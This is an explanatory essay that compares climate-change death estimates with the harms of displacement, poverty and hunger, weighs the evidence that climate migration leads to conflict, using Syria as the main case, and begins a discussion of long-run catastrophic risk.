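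If the world warmed by 4.1°C by 2100, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted would cause one additional death. That is about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans. If it warmed by 2.4°C, it would take 9,318 tonnes to cause one. A tonne does more harm on the hotter path because each further degree of warming causes more deaths than the last. On the hotter path, a million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause 5 deaths in 2046–2050 but 40 in 2096–2100.

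Total deaths by 2100 are 83 million in the hotter scenario and 9 million in the cooler one. A straight line between them gives about 26 million at 2.8°C, but the model's result would probably be lower, because each further degree of warming adds more deaths than the last. The uncertainty is wide. In Bressler's low estimate, extra emissions save lives, mainly because fewer people die of cold, and the high estimate is three times the central one.

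The results cover only deaths related to temperature, and leave out infectious disease, food supply, floods and war. Bressler surveyed 100 studies but built the curve from three, including WHO's 2014 report and an earlier version of the work by Carleton and co-authors. The agreement between these estimates therefore does not amount to three separate confirmations.

### A billion deaths

The largest well-known estimate is a billion deaths from 2°C of warming, spread over one or two centuries. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, starts from the roughly 10 million people who die each year for reasons connected with poverty. If climate change doubled that number for a century, it would cause

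10 million × 100 = 1 billion deaths.

The result depends on the doubling, which no measurement in the paper supports. Parncutt calls it an "educated guess" and gives a likely range of 300 million to 3 billion. The low figure assumes a 30% increase in deaths connected with poverty. For the high figure, Parncutt lists dangers such as failing groundwater, extinctions and nuclear war, and supposes that one or more of them could each kill 10 million people a year.

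The argument is partly right, because studies based on past deaths are a poor guide to unprecedented events and tend to leave out the ways in which climate change might do the most harm. But an estimate that includes war and social breakdown isn't an estimate of direct deaths. It would also require annual deaths to rise about twentyfold, from today's 508,000 heat deaths to 10 million.

Parncutt's rule of one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide, is close to Bressler's figure of one death per 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The similarity doesn't confirm Bressler's result, because Parncutt assumes 2°C of warming and Bressler assumes 4.1°C. At 2.4°C, Bressler's total is 9 million deaths by 2100, less than a hundredth of the billion deaths Parncutt estimates.

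Converting the estimates to deaths per year makes them easier to compare. The figures for Carleton and co-authors assume a world population of 10 billion and include the cost of adapting.

| Estimate | Deaths counted | Warming | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Heat, malaria, diarrhoea, child undernutrition | Medium-high emissions, 2030–2050 | 250,000 |
| Killick | Heat, without adaptation | Observed, 2023 | 508,000 |
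| Bressler | Temperature, with adaptation | 2.4°C by 2100 | 110,000 on average |
| Bressler | Temperature, with adaptation | 4.1°C by 2100 | 1 million on average, 4.6 million by 2100 |
| Carleton and co-authors | Temperature, with adaptation | Moderate emissions | 1.4 million in 2100 |
| Carleton and co-authors | Temperature, with adaptation | Very high emissions | 8.5 million in 2100 |
| Parncutt | All deaths connected with poverty, including war | 2°C | 10 million for a century |

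Estimates based on data range from roughly 100,000 to 1.4 million climate deaths a year for warming close to what current policies imply. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even the upper estimate is equal to only about 2% of that total.

### Why disaster deaths have fallen

Deaths from natural disasters have fallen sharply over the past century, even as the planet warmed. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, records about half a million deaths a year in the 1920s, when the world had fewer than 2 billion people. In recent decades the average has been around 40,000 to 50,000 a year, including deaths from earthquakes, in a population more than four times as large.

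Most of the deaths recorded for the 1920s came from three famines that followed droughts in China and the Soviet Union. The early decline therefore has a lot to do with trade, relief and politics. But deaths kept falling after records improved. The World Meteorological Organization found that weather disasters killed over 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s.

Warnings and shelters have greatly reduced cyclone deaths in Bangladesh. A cyclone there killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, and another killed nearly 140,000 in 1991. Before Cyclone Amphan in May 2020, the government moved about 2.4 million people to safety, and 26 died. Differences in the storms' strength and in where they struck can't account for such a large drop.

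Deaths might have fallen faster without warming, so the fall in recorded disaster deaths doesn't show that warming is harmless. It is also consistent with a rise in heat deaths, because disaster databases miss most of those. Few countries report a hot week as a disaster or connect it with the heart attacks that followed. But the trend is a good reason to doubt any projection that turns more storms into more deaths without allowing for better protection. Displacement can also rise while deaths fall, sometimes because evacuations save lives and are counted as displacement.

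### Putting a move and a death on one scale

Comparing displacement with death requires a common unit. Health researchers use the healthy life-year, one year lived in full health. To calculate how many are lost to an illness, they multiply its duration in years by a weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss as bad as death). IDMC's *A life year approach for measuring the human cost of disaster displacement* (2026) gives the example of one person who dies 20 years early and another who lives for five years with a condition weighted at 0.408. Together they lose about 22 healthy life-years.

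IDMC extends the idea to displacement, counting the time in which people function less well because they have lost housing, work or services. The following calculation uses the same unit, but its starting numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that an average displacement costs 0.2 healthy life-years and an average death costs 40. Then

40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 displacements are as bad as one death.

Disasters caused 29.9 million movements in 2025. If 200 movements are as bad as one death, this displacement was as bad as about 150,000 deaths.

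The result is only as reliable as the 0.2 figure. The loss per movement is w × t, where w is the weight for being displaced and t is the number of years the harm lasts, so the result changes in proportion to either number.

| Assumed harm of each movement | Life-years lost | Equivalent deaths for 29.9 million movements |
|---|---|---|
| Three nights in a shelter, weight 0.05 | 0.0004 | About 300 |
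| Three years of mild anxiety, weight 0.054 | 0.16 | About 121,000 |
| One year of serious hardship, weight 0.2 | 0.2 | About 150,000 |
| Five years of severe hardship, weight 0.3 | 1.5 | About 1.1 million |

The second row uses numbers from an index published by the economist Ilan Noy. According to the economics site VoxEU, the index gives everyone affected by a disaster the weight that WHO assigned to anxiety about a diagnosis, and assumes they take three years to recover. The UN's disaster office, UNISDR, adopted the measure in its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*.

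The index also converts damage to buildings and infrastructure into lost years of human effort. Noy (2015) applied it to two disasters of 2011 and found that floods in Thailand caused the loss of 2.64 million life-years, and earthquakes in New Zealand 180,000. The Thai floods killed about 800 people, which at 40 years per death accounts for 32,000 life-years, little more than 1% of the total. Deaths can therefore be a small part of the harm the index measures, if one accepts that ruined factories and years of mild anxiety can be measured on the same scale as deaths.

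Displacement doesn't necessarily account for the rest. PreventionWeb's *Disaster losses and statistics* reports that disasters affected 93.1 million people in 2023 and caused 26.4 million displacements. Applying Noy's weight for anxiety to everyone affected gives about 15 million life-years, compared with 4.3 million for the displacements alone. Counting only displacements leaves out the many people who were harmed but stayed at home.

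### How long does displacement last?

Another way to estimate the harm is to count the people still displaced, which avoids guessing how long each movement lasts. At the end of 2025, 13.6 million people were still displaced by disasters. If this number was typical of the whole year and each person lost 0.2 of a healthy year, the loss was 2.7 million life-years, equivalent to 68,000 deaths at 40 years lost per death.

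This is less than half the earlier result because most displacement is short. When the number of displaced people is stable, it equals the number of movements per year multiplied by the average time away from home. With 13.6 million people displaced and 29.9 million movements per year, that average is about five and a half months. For a displacement of that length to equal a loss of 0.2 life-years, the weight would need to be 0.44, slightly above the weight used for moderate depression in global health statistics. That seems too high for an average evacuee, unless the harm continues after people go home.

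The average is rough because the number of displaced people changed during 2025 and officials lose track of many families. It also combines millions of people who were away from home for a weekend with some who have been away for years. For most purposes, it is better to separate these groups than to apply one weight to both.

### Where the ranking flips

Displacement does more harm than death when the loss per movement exceeds

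(number of deaths × years lost per death) ÷ number of movements.

The threshold depends heavily on which deaths and which movements one compares.

| Movements in a year | Deaths in a year | Years lost per death | Loss per movement at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9 million, all disasters in 2025 | 45,000, recent average in recorded disasters | 40 | 0.06 |
| 29.9 million, all disasters in 2025 | 508,000, heat deaths due to warming in 2023 | 40 | 0.68 |
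| 29.9 million, all disasters in 2025 | 508,000, heat deaths due to warming in 2023 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 7.2 million, World Bank's high-end projection | 250,000, WHO's projection | 40 | 1.4 |

Displacement accounts for more harm than recorded disaster deaths even if each movement takes away only about three weeks of healthy life. This is probably right for storms and floods in most years, since they now kill few people for each million they displace.

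Most people who die from heat are old and many are ill, so once heat deaths are included, 10 years lost per death may be closer to the truth than 40. At 10 years, the hypothetical loss of 0.2 life-years per movement is just enough for the total loss from displacement to exceed that from deaths. But these two rows overstate displacement relative to deaths, because they compare all disaster movements with only the deaths due to warming. If warming caused a tenth of the 27.2 million weather-related movements, which is only a guess, the threshold would be 1.9 life-years per movement at 10 years per death, and 7.5 at 40.

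The last row is the fairest comparison, because both numbers estimate the difference that climate change makes up to 2050. If each death means the loss of 40 healthy life-years, each climate migrant would have to lose 1.4 for migration to do as much harm as the deaths. But the victims in WHO's projection are mostly children, who lose more than 40 years, and at 60 years per death the threshold rises to 2.1. Both thresholds may be too low, because the World Bank figure is the high end of its most pessimistic scenario and WHO's estimate leaves out several causes of death.

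A loss of 1.4 to 2.1 years is possible for a family that ends up in a slum without work or clean water, but much less plausible as an average for everyone who moves, since many move to earn more.

### What displaced people lose

A weight of 0.2 can be far too low for displacement, because some people die of it. In the emergencies described earlier, the median death rate was 2.5 times normal among people displaced within their country and 1.5 times normal among those who stayed. If the normal rate is 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year, displaced people suffer 10 more deaths per 1,000 each year than those who stayed. At 40 years of life lost per death, that is an average loss of 0.4 life-years per person for every year of displacement, before counting any illness or hardship.

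That figure can't be applied to all disasters, because moving may not have caused the whole difference and most of the surveys come from wars. A family that spends two nights in a Philippine school hall faces far less danger than people displaced by war.

Even a short evacuation can kill frail people. Nomura and colleagues found that residents of five nursing homes who had to leave after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The increase varied a lot between homes and was smaller where staff had prepared the move and continued the residents' usual care. Nursing homes also have to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

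Psychological harm can outlast the displacement itself. Kessler and colleagues surveyed people from the areas hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and found that post-traumatic stress was more common in a second round of interviews, about a year after the first. As a rough illustration, if one displaced person in ten has moderate depression for two years as a result, with a weight of 0.4, the average loss is 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.08 life-years. So a loss of 0.2 life-years isn't absurd for people whose homes are destroyed, even if they find somewhere else to live quite soon.

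### What people gain by moving

An evacuation, like flight from famine, should be compared with staying put. Bangladesh evacuated 2.4 million people in 2020. If each spent three nights in a shelter at a weight of 0.05, the loss was about 1,000 life-years, equivalent to 25 deaths. The evacuation was worthwhile if it saved more than one life for every 97,000 people who moved. Given how many people earlier cyclones killed, it almost certainly saved many more than that.

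Some people live longer because a disaster forced them to leave. Deryugina and Molitor (2020), in *Does When You Die Depend on Where You Live?*, followed elderly and disabled people who lived in New Orleans before Katrina. Although the hurricane killed some of them immediately, the share still alive eight years later was about 2 percentage points higher than it would have been without the hurricane, mostly because many had moved to places with lower death rates. Another study, using tax records, found that the incomes of Katrina's victims fell at first, recovered within a few years, and then overtook those of similar people elsewhere.

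Being forced to move can also help children even when it doesn't help their parents. In 1973 lava buried about a third of the houses in an Icelandic fishing town. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) compared families whose houses were destroyed with neighbours whose houses survived. Children from the destroyed houses were more likely to leave for good, and those who left got more education and earned much more. Their parents were slightly worse off.

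Iceland and the United States could give displaced people money, schools and a choice of towns with jobs, so these results may not hold in Chad or Bangladesh. The best evidence from poorer countries concerns people who chose to move. Beegle, De Weerdt and Dercon (2011) traced people from the Kagera region of Tanzania for over a decade and compared migrants with members of the same original households who stayed. Moving added 36 percentage points to migrants' consumption growth. This comparison removes differences between families, though more ambitious siblings may still be likelier to leave.

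The experiment in Bangladesh that paid for poor people's bus fares avoids that problem because the researchers chose at random who received the money. Families that sent someone away because of the offer consumed about a third more than they otherwise would have. But a much larger version of the programme later failed to increase migration, and the charity running it closed it in 2019. The gain from moving may be real but hard to reproduce.

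These gains make it hard to defend any single figure for the net harm of climate migration. If half of a group of migrants lose 0.4 healthy life-years each and the other half gain 0.3, the average loss is only 0.05, even though half the group was badly harmed. The average also leaves out people who stay behind, such as an elderly parent who loses their carer.

On the available evidence, direct deaths probably do more harm than climate migration. Migration could still do more harm if most future migrants were forced from their homes with nothing, or if nearly all the extra deaths were among people who would soon have died anyway.

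### Added poverty

Poverty, like displacement and death, could be the main social consequence of climate change. A drought can destroy a family's harvest and make them poor whether or not anyone leaves, and poverty is probably a more common result than migration.

In 2026, 811 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day, the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty. That is one person in ten, a share that hasn't changed since 2019, according to the bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). About 2.9 billion more lived on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, and one bad year can push many of them back into extreme poverty.

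*The Present-Day Poverty Consequences of Climate Change* (Bentze, Mahler and Wollburg, 2025) estimates how much of this poverty climate change has already caused. It takes the effect of warming on each country's economic output since 1960 and calculates how many more people the lost income would leave below the poverty line. By this estimate, climate change has put up to 95 million more people in extreme poverty, and nearly 80 million of them, about a tenth of the 811 million, are still affected. The paper projects that the number will reach around 100 million by 2050.

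Projections of added poverty vary almost as much as those of migration. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported a World Bank estimate of 100 million more poor people by 2030. According to Development Initiatives' *An uncertain road*, the World Bank later modelled the effect through farm output, food prices, disasters, labour productivity and health, and revised its estimate to between 32 million and 132 million for the same year. A 2025 World Bank report projected that lost income would push 41 million more people into extreme poverty by 2050, and up to 148.8 million under harsher assumptions, according to Dawn's *Climate change may push 41m more into extreme poverty by 2050*.

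The main projection for 2050 is lower than the estimate for today, partly because the studies use different methods. Economic growth also lowers the projection, since a 5% loss of income pushes fewer people below a fixed line once most people in a country are well above it.

The weakest part of these estimates is the link between temperature and national income. Economists disagree about how large the effect is and whether it lasts. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted one of the most widely cited studies of it after critics found problems with the study's data and treatment of uncertainty. National averages also don't show who loses income. If droughts mostly hit poor farmers, the increase in poverty could be larger than estimates based on national output.

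Still, poverty seems to cause far more harm than displacement at present. The nearly 80 million people kept poor by climate change are about six times the 13.6 million displaced by disasters at the end of 2025, and many of those disasters would have happened without any warming. If a year of displacement costs 0.2 healthy life-years, the two groups suffer the same total harm when a year of extreme poverty costs only 0.034. If warming caused a tenth of the displacement, the break-even figure would fall to 0.0034, little more than a day of healthy life. The ranking would be unlikely to change even if climate change kept only half as many people poor as estimated.

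The figures for 2050 are closer. The World Bank's range for climate migrants is about 44 million to 216 million, and its range for additional people in extreme poverty is 41 million to 148.8 million. But the migration total accumulates over decades and includes people who are better off in their new homes, whereas the poverty total includes only people who are poor in 2050. Someone who moved in 2028 and found decent work by 2030 would be in the first total but not the second.

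### Added hunger

Hunger is harder to rank. The projected 8 million to 80 million more people at risk in 2050 are fewer than the high-end figure for migration, but chronic hunger clearly leaves a person worse off, and migration may not. If each additional hungry person lost 0.1 of a healthy year, the annual loss would be 0.8 million to 8 million life-years. The World Bank's high-end projection of 7.2 million migrants a year, at 0.2 life-years each, gives 1.4 million. On these assumptions, hunger does more harm than migration except near the low end of its projected range.

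The totals for hunger, poverty and migration can't be added because some people are counted in more than one. The hunger total also overlaps with the death total, since undernutrition is the largest cause of climate deaths in WHO's projection for 2030.

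## Testing whether climate migration leads to conflict

The comparison of displacement with direct deaths left out people who die in wars. A civil war can kill hundreds of thousands of people, so if climate migration made such wars noticeably more likely, even a small number of migrants could matter a great deal. The argument that it does has four links:

1. Climate stress makes people move.
2. Their arrival strains the place that receives them.
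3. The strain turns into violence.
4. The violence spreads to other states.

The evidence for the first link is fairly good, though the effect is modest and most of the movement is within countries. For the second and third, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) describes a plausible mechanism, in which newcomers compete for jobs and resources, usually in cities, and social divisions deepen.

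A whole chain like this is less likely than any one of its links. If, for example, each of the last three links follows from the one before it one time in five, a wave of climate migration would lead to violence between states 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the time, or less than once in a hundred. The real chances vary a lot between countries, and all of them could be high at once in a state that is already close to war.

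### From drought to uprising in Syria

Syria is the case that people cite most. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Greenhouse gas emissions have dried the region. Kelley and colleagues fitted a long-term trend to its winter rainfall and estimated that human influence had made a drought as long and severe as Syria's more than twice as likely.
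2. The drought struck a country that had already used up much of its groundwater, and farming in the north-east collapsed.
3. As many as 1.5 million people left for the edges of the cities, which had recently taken in large numbers of Iraqi refugees.
4. Overcrowding, unemployment and inequality in these areas contributed to the uprising of 2011, which turned into a civil war.

Most of their original work went into the first step. For the last step, they relied on news reports and other secondary sources and acknowledged that their statistics didn't establish a causal link between climate change and the war. Politicians were less careful. Barack Obama said that drought had helped fuel the early unrest, and Prince Charles called it one of the major reasons for the war.

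### The case against the Syrian story

In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) examined each step and found little evidence for any.

Selby and colleagues agreed that north-eastern Syria had a severe drought. In the winter of 2007–2008, the city of Deir ez-Zor received only 12% of its normal rain. But the drought lasted three years, not the five or six that some writers claim, and over those three years Aleppo, Damascus and Homs had above-average rainfall. They also doubted the drying trend, which was based on 25 rainfall stations. Only five of these showed significant drying, even by a lenient standard, and most of the decline came from one dry decade.

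The figure of 1.5 million migrants came from a single news report that quoted one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues suspect that the official meant the number of people affected by the drought, which the UN put at 1.3 million. The UN and the government usually estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had moved, or perhaps 200,000 to 500,000 people. Many of them might have left anyway, since the north-eastern province of Hasakah was already losing an estimated 1.7% of its population a year in the late 1990s.

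Selby and colleagues roughly estimated urban growth between 2003 and 2010 to see how much this migration could have added to pressure on the cities.

| Source of urban growth | People |
|---|---|
| Births minus deaths | +1.5 million |
| Iraqi refugees | +1.5 million |
| Ordinary migration from the countryside | +1 million |
| Workers no longer travelling back and forth to Lebanon | +200,000 |
| Emigration from Syrian cities | −450,000 |
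| Migration from the north-east in 2008–2009 | +200,000 to 500,000 |

By this estimate, migrants from the north-east account for 4% to 12% of the growth, whereas Kelley and colleagues implied about half. Even if 1.5 million people had come from the north-east, they would account for only 29% of the growth in this table.

Farmers also faced shocks other than the drought. The government ended fuel subsidies in May 2008, which raised fuel prices by 342% overnight, and ended fertiliser subsidies a year later. A late frost damaged the 2008 wheat crop, and new laws made it easier to evict tenants and harder to sell land in Hasakah. Selby and colleagues conclude that economic liberalisation probably caused more of the migration than the drought did. But the two causes are hard to separate, because most wheat farmers in Hasakah irrigated with pumped water. They had to pump more when the rain failed,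 so expensive fuel did the most damage in a drought.

Their best evidence concerns the mass protests, which began in Dara'a, a southern town that had received close to normal rainfall. Local notables presented the government with 13 demands, including political reform, the removal of officials and lower fuel prices. None mentioned drought or migrants. One of the researchers, Christiane Fröhlich, interviewed Syrian refugees in Jordan and heard in only one of 32 interviews that migrants from the north-east had taken part in the early unrest. Several interviewees recalled that the migrants had gone home when the protests started.

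### The replies and the later evidence

According to Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria*, Kelley and colleagues replied that they had called climate only one of many contributing factors, and that nothing in the critique refuted this. Peter Gleick, a water researcher whose work Selby and colleagues had also criticised, accused them of attacking a straw man. He also objected that they had defined drought by rainfall alone, ignoring temperature, soil moisture and groundwater, and that about thirty interviews were too few. The interviews are also limited because they took place more than three years after the protests, and nearly all of them in two refugee camps.

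Selby and colleagues answered that calling climate "a contributory factor" is close to meaningless without saying how large a factor, because no evidence could show the claim to be false. This seems right, since the phrase covers both a drought that moved a few hundred families into restless suburbs and one that made the war twice as likely.

In *A comment on “climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited”*, Hendrix (2017) called the critique a necessary correction and pointed out that the same drought affected Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus without leading to widespread violence. But he worried that readers would conclude that climate never affects conflict. Most research finds that climate shocks somewhat raise the probability of violence, which can be true even if nobody can show that a particular war would not have happened without one.

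The strongest later evidence for the migration link comes from *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019), which used the brightness of lights at night to estimate where people had moved. Lights dimmed in the areas with the worst drought, while protests were more common in areas that the drought had affected less. In Sunni Arab areas, places that grew brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to have protests. Migrants adding to local grievances could explain this, but so could protests being more common in growing towns, and lights can also brighten because of new buildings or Iraqi refugees. Across all areas, the association between brighter lights and protest disappeared once Ash and Obradovich added controls, as Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues note in *The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (2023), which summarizes 25 papers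 on the dispute.

Satellite images of farmland provide evidence against the claim that drought migration led to the Syrian uprising. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, found that by 2010 farmers were again cultivating nearly all the cropland that had lain fallow during the drought. As *The role of drought in Syrian war was exaggerated* (2022) reports, this suggests that many of the people who had left returned before the uprising, though neighbours could also have taken over the fields. Angermayr and colleagues describe a later survey of Syrian farmers, few of whom had migrated during the worst of the drought.

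The drought probably made some Syrians move, but there is no good evidence that those migrants helped start the war. The drought could still have contributed in other ways, for example by making farmers who stayed home angry with the government. In that case, Syria would be evidence that drought can lead to conflict, but not that migration does.

### Violence in places that receive migrants

A single country's experience can't show how often migration leads to violence. In an early, broader study in 2007, the political scientist Rafael Reuveny collected 38 cases of migration in which environmental problems had played a part and found some form of conflict in 19.

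Half is a high proportion, but hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 17 of 38 similar places without such migrants also had conflict, migration would account for only two of the 19 cases. Reuveny also counted very different kinds of conflict, and in many cases poverty or ethnic rivalry could have caused both the migration and the violence.

Later studies have better designs and mixed results:

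- Cattaneo and Bosetti (2017) found no significant relationship between the presence of international climate migrants and conflict in the countries that received them, according to Abel, Brottrager and colleagues (2019), in *Climate, conflict and forced migration*.
- Ghimire, Ferreira and Dorfman (2015) studied displacement by large floods in 126 countries. Displacement didn't start new civil conflicts, but it did make existing ones more likely to continue.
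- Bhavnani and Lacina (2015) used weather in migrants' home states to isolate the effect of migration within India. More migrants led to more riots in the receiving states, but less so where the state's politics were aligned with those of the central government.
- Petrova (2021) found that migration after floods in Bangladesh did not increase protests in the districts where migrants arrived, although other internal migration did.

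The Indian study is the best evidence that migration caused by the weather can lead to violence. But it concerns riots, which are much smaller than civil wars, and the importance of political alignment suggests that governments can do a lot to prevent them. The difference between India and Bangladesh may also arise because Indian migrants more often move to a state with a different language and local parties that campaign against outsiders.

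Migration caused by slow-onset hazards may carry more risk of conflict than migration caused by floods. Koubi and colleagues (2018) surveyed migrants in five developing countries and found that those who had left because of gradual problems such as drought were more likely to perceive conflict in the places they moved to than those who had fled a sudden disaster. The study measured migrants' perceptions, so it doesn't show that they caused any conflict.

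### When war comes before migration

Abel and colleagues tested a different order of events, in which drought leads to conflict and conflict leads people to seek asylum abroad. They used asylum applications between 157 countries from 2006 to 2015 and estimated three equations together. The first predicts whether the home country has a conflict, the second whether anyone from there applies for asylum in a given destination, and the third how many people apply. In simplified form, the first is

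P(conflict in country i) = Φ(a + b × SPEIᵢ + controls),

where SPEI is an index of rainfall minus evaporation, with lower values meaning drier conditions, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If drought causes conflict, b should be negative.

For 2010–2012, b was −1.24 and statistically significant. A one-standard-deviation decrease in the index raised the probability of asylum applications to a given destination by about 3 percentage points. Conflict also increased the number of applications by 95% to 146%, depending on the period.

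The link from drought to conflict is fragile. It was close to zero for 2007–2009. For 2010–2012, it was no longer significant when Abel and colleagues excluded North Africa and Western Asia, where the Arab Spring took place, or when they counted only conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths. They tested five periods, which makes a chance result more likely. Five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, but the true figure is lower because these periods overlap. Abel and colleagues conclude that the effect was limited to a particular time and place.

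Even if the effect is real, it doesn't support the claim that migration causes war, because in this model people move after the fighting starts. Some of the correlation between migration and conflict elsewhere probably also arises because fighting leads people to move.

War also makes people more vulnerable to the next drought. The Syrian war forced more than half of the country's 22 million people from their homes and caused its water and sanitation systems to break down, according to *Climate change, armed conflict, forced displacement, and epidemic-prone diseases*. Someone who has lost a farm, a well and most of their savings has little left to cope with a failed rainy season. Eklund and colleagues argue that Syrian farming may now be closer to collapse than before the uprising. Sudan's famine also fits this pattern. The evidence that war makes people more vulnerable to drought is much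 stronger than the evidence for the popular story that climate migration leads to war.

### How climate ranks among the causes of civil war

In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the wider dispute about climate and civil conflict. They interviewed 11 experts, including some who had publicly disagreed with each other, and then had them deliberate as a group. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. According to New Security Beat, the experts judged other causes much more important, including low economic development, weak states, economic shocks and social polarisation.

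"Climate" here includes natural droughts as well as those that warming made worse. It also covers every route from climate to conflict, and migration is only one of them. Suppose that a poor country has a 1% chance of a new civil war each year, that climate accounts for a tenth of that risk, and that a fifth of the climate effect works through migration. Migration then adds

1% × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02%,

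or one additional war for every 5,000 such country-years. With 50 countries in this position, that is one war per century. The one-fifth is a guess, and given the studies of receiving areas it may well be too high.

The experts expected climate to affect conflict more in future. They put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C, according to Stanford University's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?* These figures are informed opinions, since nobody has observed a world at either temperature, but they are probably the best available because we can learn little from past weather about conditions outside the historical range.

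### Can the violence spread between states?

The closest historical parallel to climate migration leading to war is the four-day war between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969. About 300,000 Salvadorans had moved to Honduras, many because they couldn't get land at home. When Honduras began evicting them from farms, tensions rose and El Salvador invaded. But the land shortage came from concentrated ownership and population growth, not climate change.

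Nearly ten million people fled to India in 1971 to escape a military crackdown in what is now Bangladesh. The cost of sheltering them was one reason India intervened, so their flight also contributed to a war between states. A cyclone had struck the region a few months before the crackdown, in 1970. It influenced politics mainly because anger at the government's poor relief effort strengthened the independence movement.

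Statistical studies disagree about whether refugees spread war. Salehyan and Gleditsch (2006) found that countries hosting refugees from their neighbours were more likely to have civil wars of their own. Zhou and Shaver (2021) looked at smaller areas within countries and found no evidence that hosting refugees started new conflicts or prolonged existing ones. The later study is more convincing, because a war next door can spread through weapons and fighters as well as through refugees, and these causes are hard to separate when comparing whole countries. War refugees are also the migrants most likely to spread conflict, because armed groups sometimes recruit in their camps. Such recruitment is less likely among farmers who have moved because of drought.

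### Political reaction in destination countries

Migration can change politics in a destination country even if migrants commit no violence. Voters may turn to parties that promise to keep migrants out, and governments may close borders or quarrel with neighbouring countries over who should take them.

The political response can be large compared with the number of arrivals. About 1.3 million people applied for asylum in the European Union in 2015, roughly one for every 400 residents. In Germany, which received the most, the anti-immigration party AfD rose from 4.7% of the vote in 2013 to 12.6% in 2017. Dinas and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of arrivals by comparing Greek islands close to the Turkish coast with similar ones farther away. Support for the far-right party Golden Dawn rose by 2 percentage points where refugees landed, an increase of almost half, even though most refugees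 moved on within days.

Voters don't always react this way. Steinmayr (2021) found that support for the far right rose in Austrian towns that refugees only passed through, but fell in towns that housed them. The cause of the migration may also matter. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Arias and Blair (2022) found that people were more willing to accept climate migrants than economic migrants, but most willing to accept refugees fleeing persecution.

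How much climate adds to this depends on how many people it sends across borders, which so far seems to be few. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Can the effects of climatic change predict asylum migration to Europe?* notes that Europe rejects about half of asylum claims, so people might be applying for reasons other than persecution, possibly including drought. But when Schutte and colleagues at the institute tested this in 2021, they found that weather was a weak predictor of asylum applications, while violence and repression in the home country predicted them much better.

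Fear of future migrants can provoke a political reaction whether or not climate change has caused migration. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, suggests that campaigners may have used the image of "tides of migrants" to win support for Brexit in 2016, but he gives no data on voters. If this is true, exaggerated forecasts of climate migration could do political harm.

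The route to conflict through voters' reactions to migrants is better supported than the one through violence by migrants. It needs fewer steps, and studies with good comparison groups have found that migrants' arrival changes how people vote. Its most likely result is tighter borders, which would leave more people stuck in dangerous places. These studies don't address whether it could also raise the catastrophic risk of war between major powers.

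### What government security assessments assert

Governments often make stronger claims than researchers do. *Divided Environments* (2022), a book by Selby and two colleagues, quotes national security strategies that describe climate change as possibly the greatest challenge to global stability and warn of "major inter-state conflict". Intelligence agencies can be more cautious. In a 2021 National Intelligence Estimate, American agencies predicted more instability and cross-border migration by 2040, but they had only low to moderate confidence in their judgements about how the physical effects of climate change would influence conflict between states.

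In January 2026 the British government published a national security assessment of global biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse. It concludes with high confidence that ecosystem degradation is likely to bring conflict, migration and more competition between states for resources. The reasoning is that damage to forests, reefs and rivers would reduce supplies of food and water, which would push people to move and groups to fight over what remains.

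The assessment deals with reasonable worst cases, which are a sensible basis for planning but not forecasts. It also gives little evidence that migration leads to conflict. It cites an estimate that a 1% rise in food insecurity leads 1.9% more people to migrate, which appears to come from a 2017 World Food Programme study of refugees. In a country that 10,000 refugees leave each year, a 1% rise would mean another 190 people leaving, but the estimate doesn't cover what happens where they arrive.

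"High confidence" in such a document means the judgement of analysts, who may have seen classified information. Outsiders can't check that, and official judgements on this subject have been wrong before. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, said that the war in Darfur had begun as an ecological crisis, arising partly from climate change. Selby and colleagues point out that the fighting didn't take place during a drought or directly after one.

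## Weighing migration in assessments of long-run catastrophic risk

In research on long-run catastrophic risk, migration matters mainly because it might make war between nuclear powers more likely or leave governments less able to deal with other dangers. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) is probably the most detailed attempt to quantify this. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, so Halstead looks mainly for lasting harm, such as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

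### Why the argument is about indirect risk

Halstead modelled extinction from the direct effects of warming in several ways and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. The most plausible route would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes further warming until the oceans evaporate. Models suggest that this needs at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, about seven times the level in 2022, and there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. *Climate change*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the direct risk of extinction below 1 in a million. People could still live and farm in parts of the world even after 13°C of warming, which is about the most the charity's researchers think possible on a short timescale.

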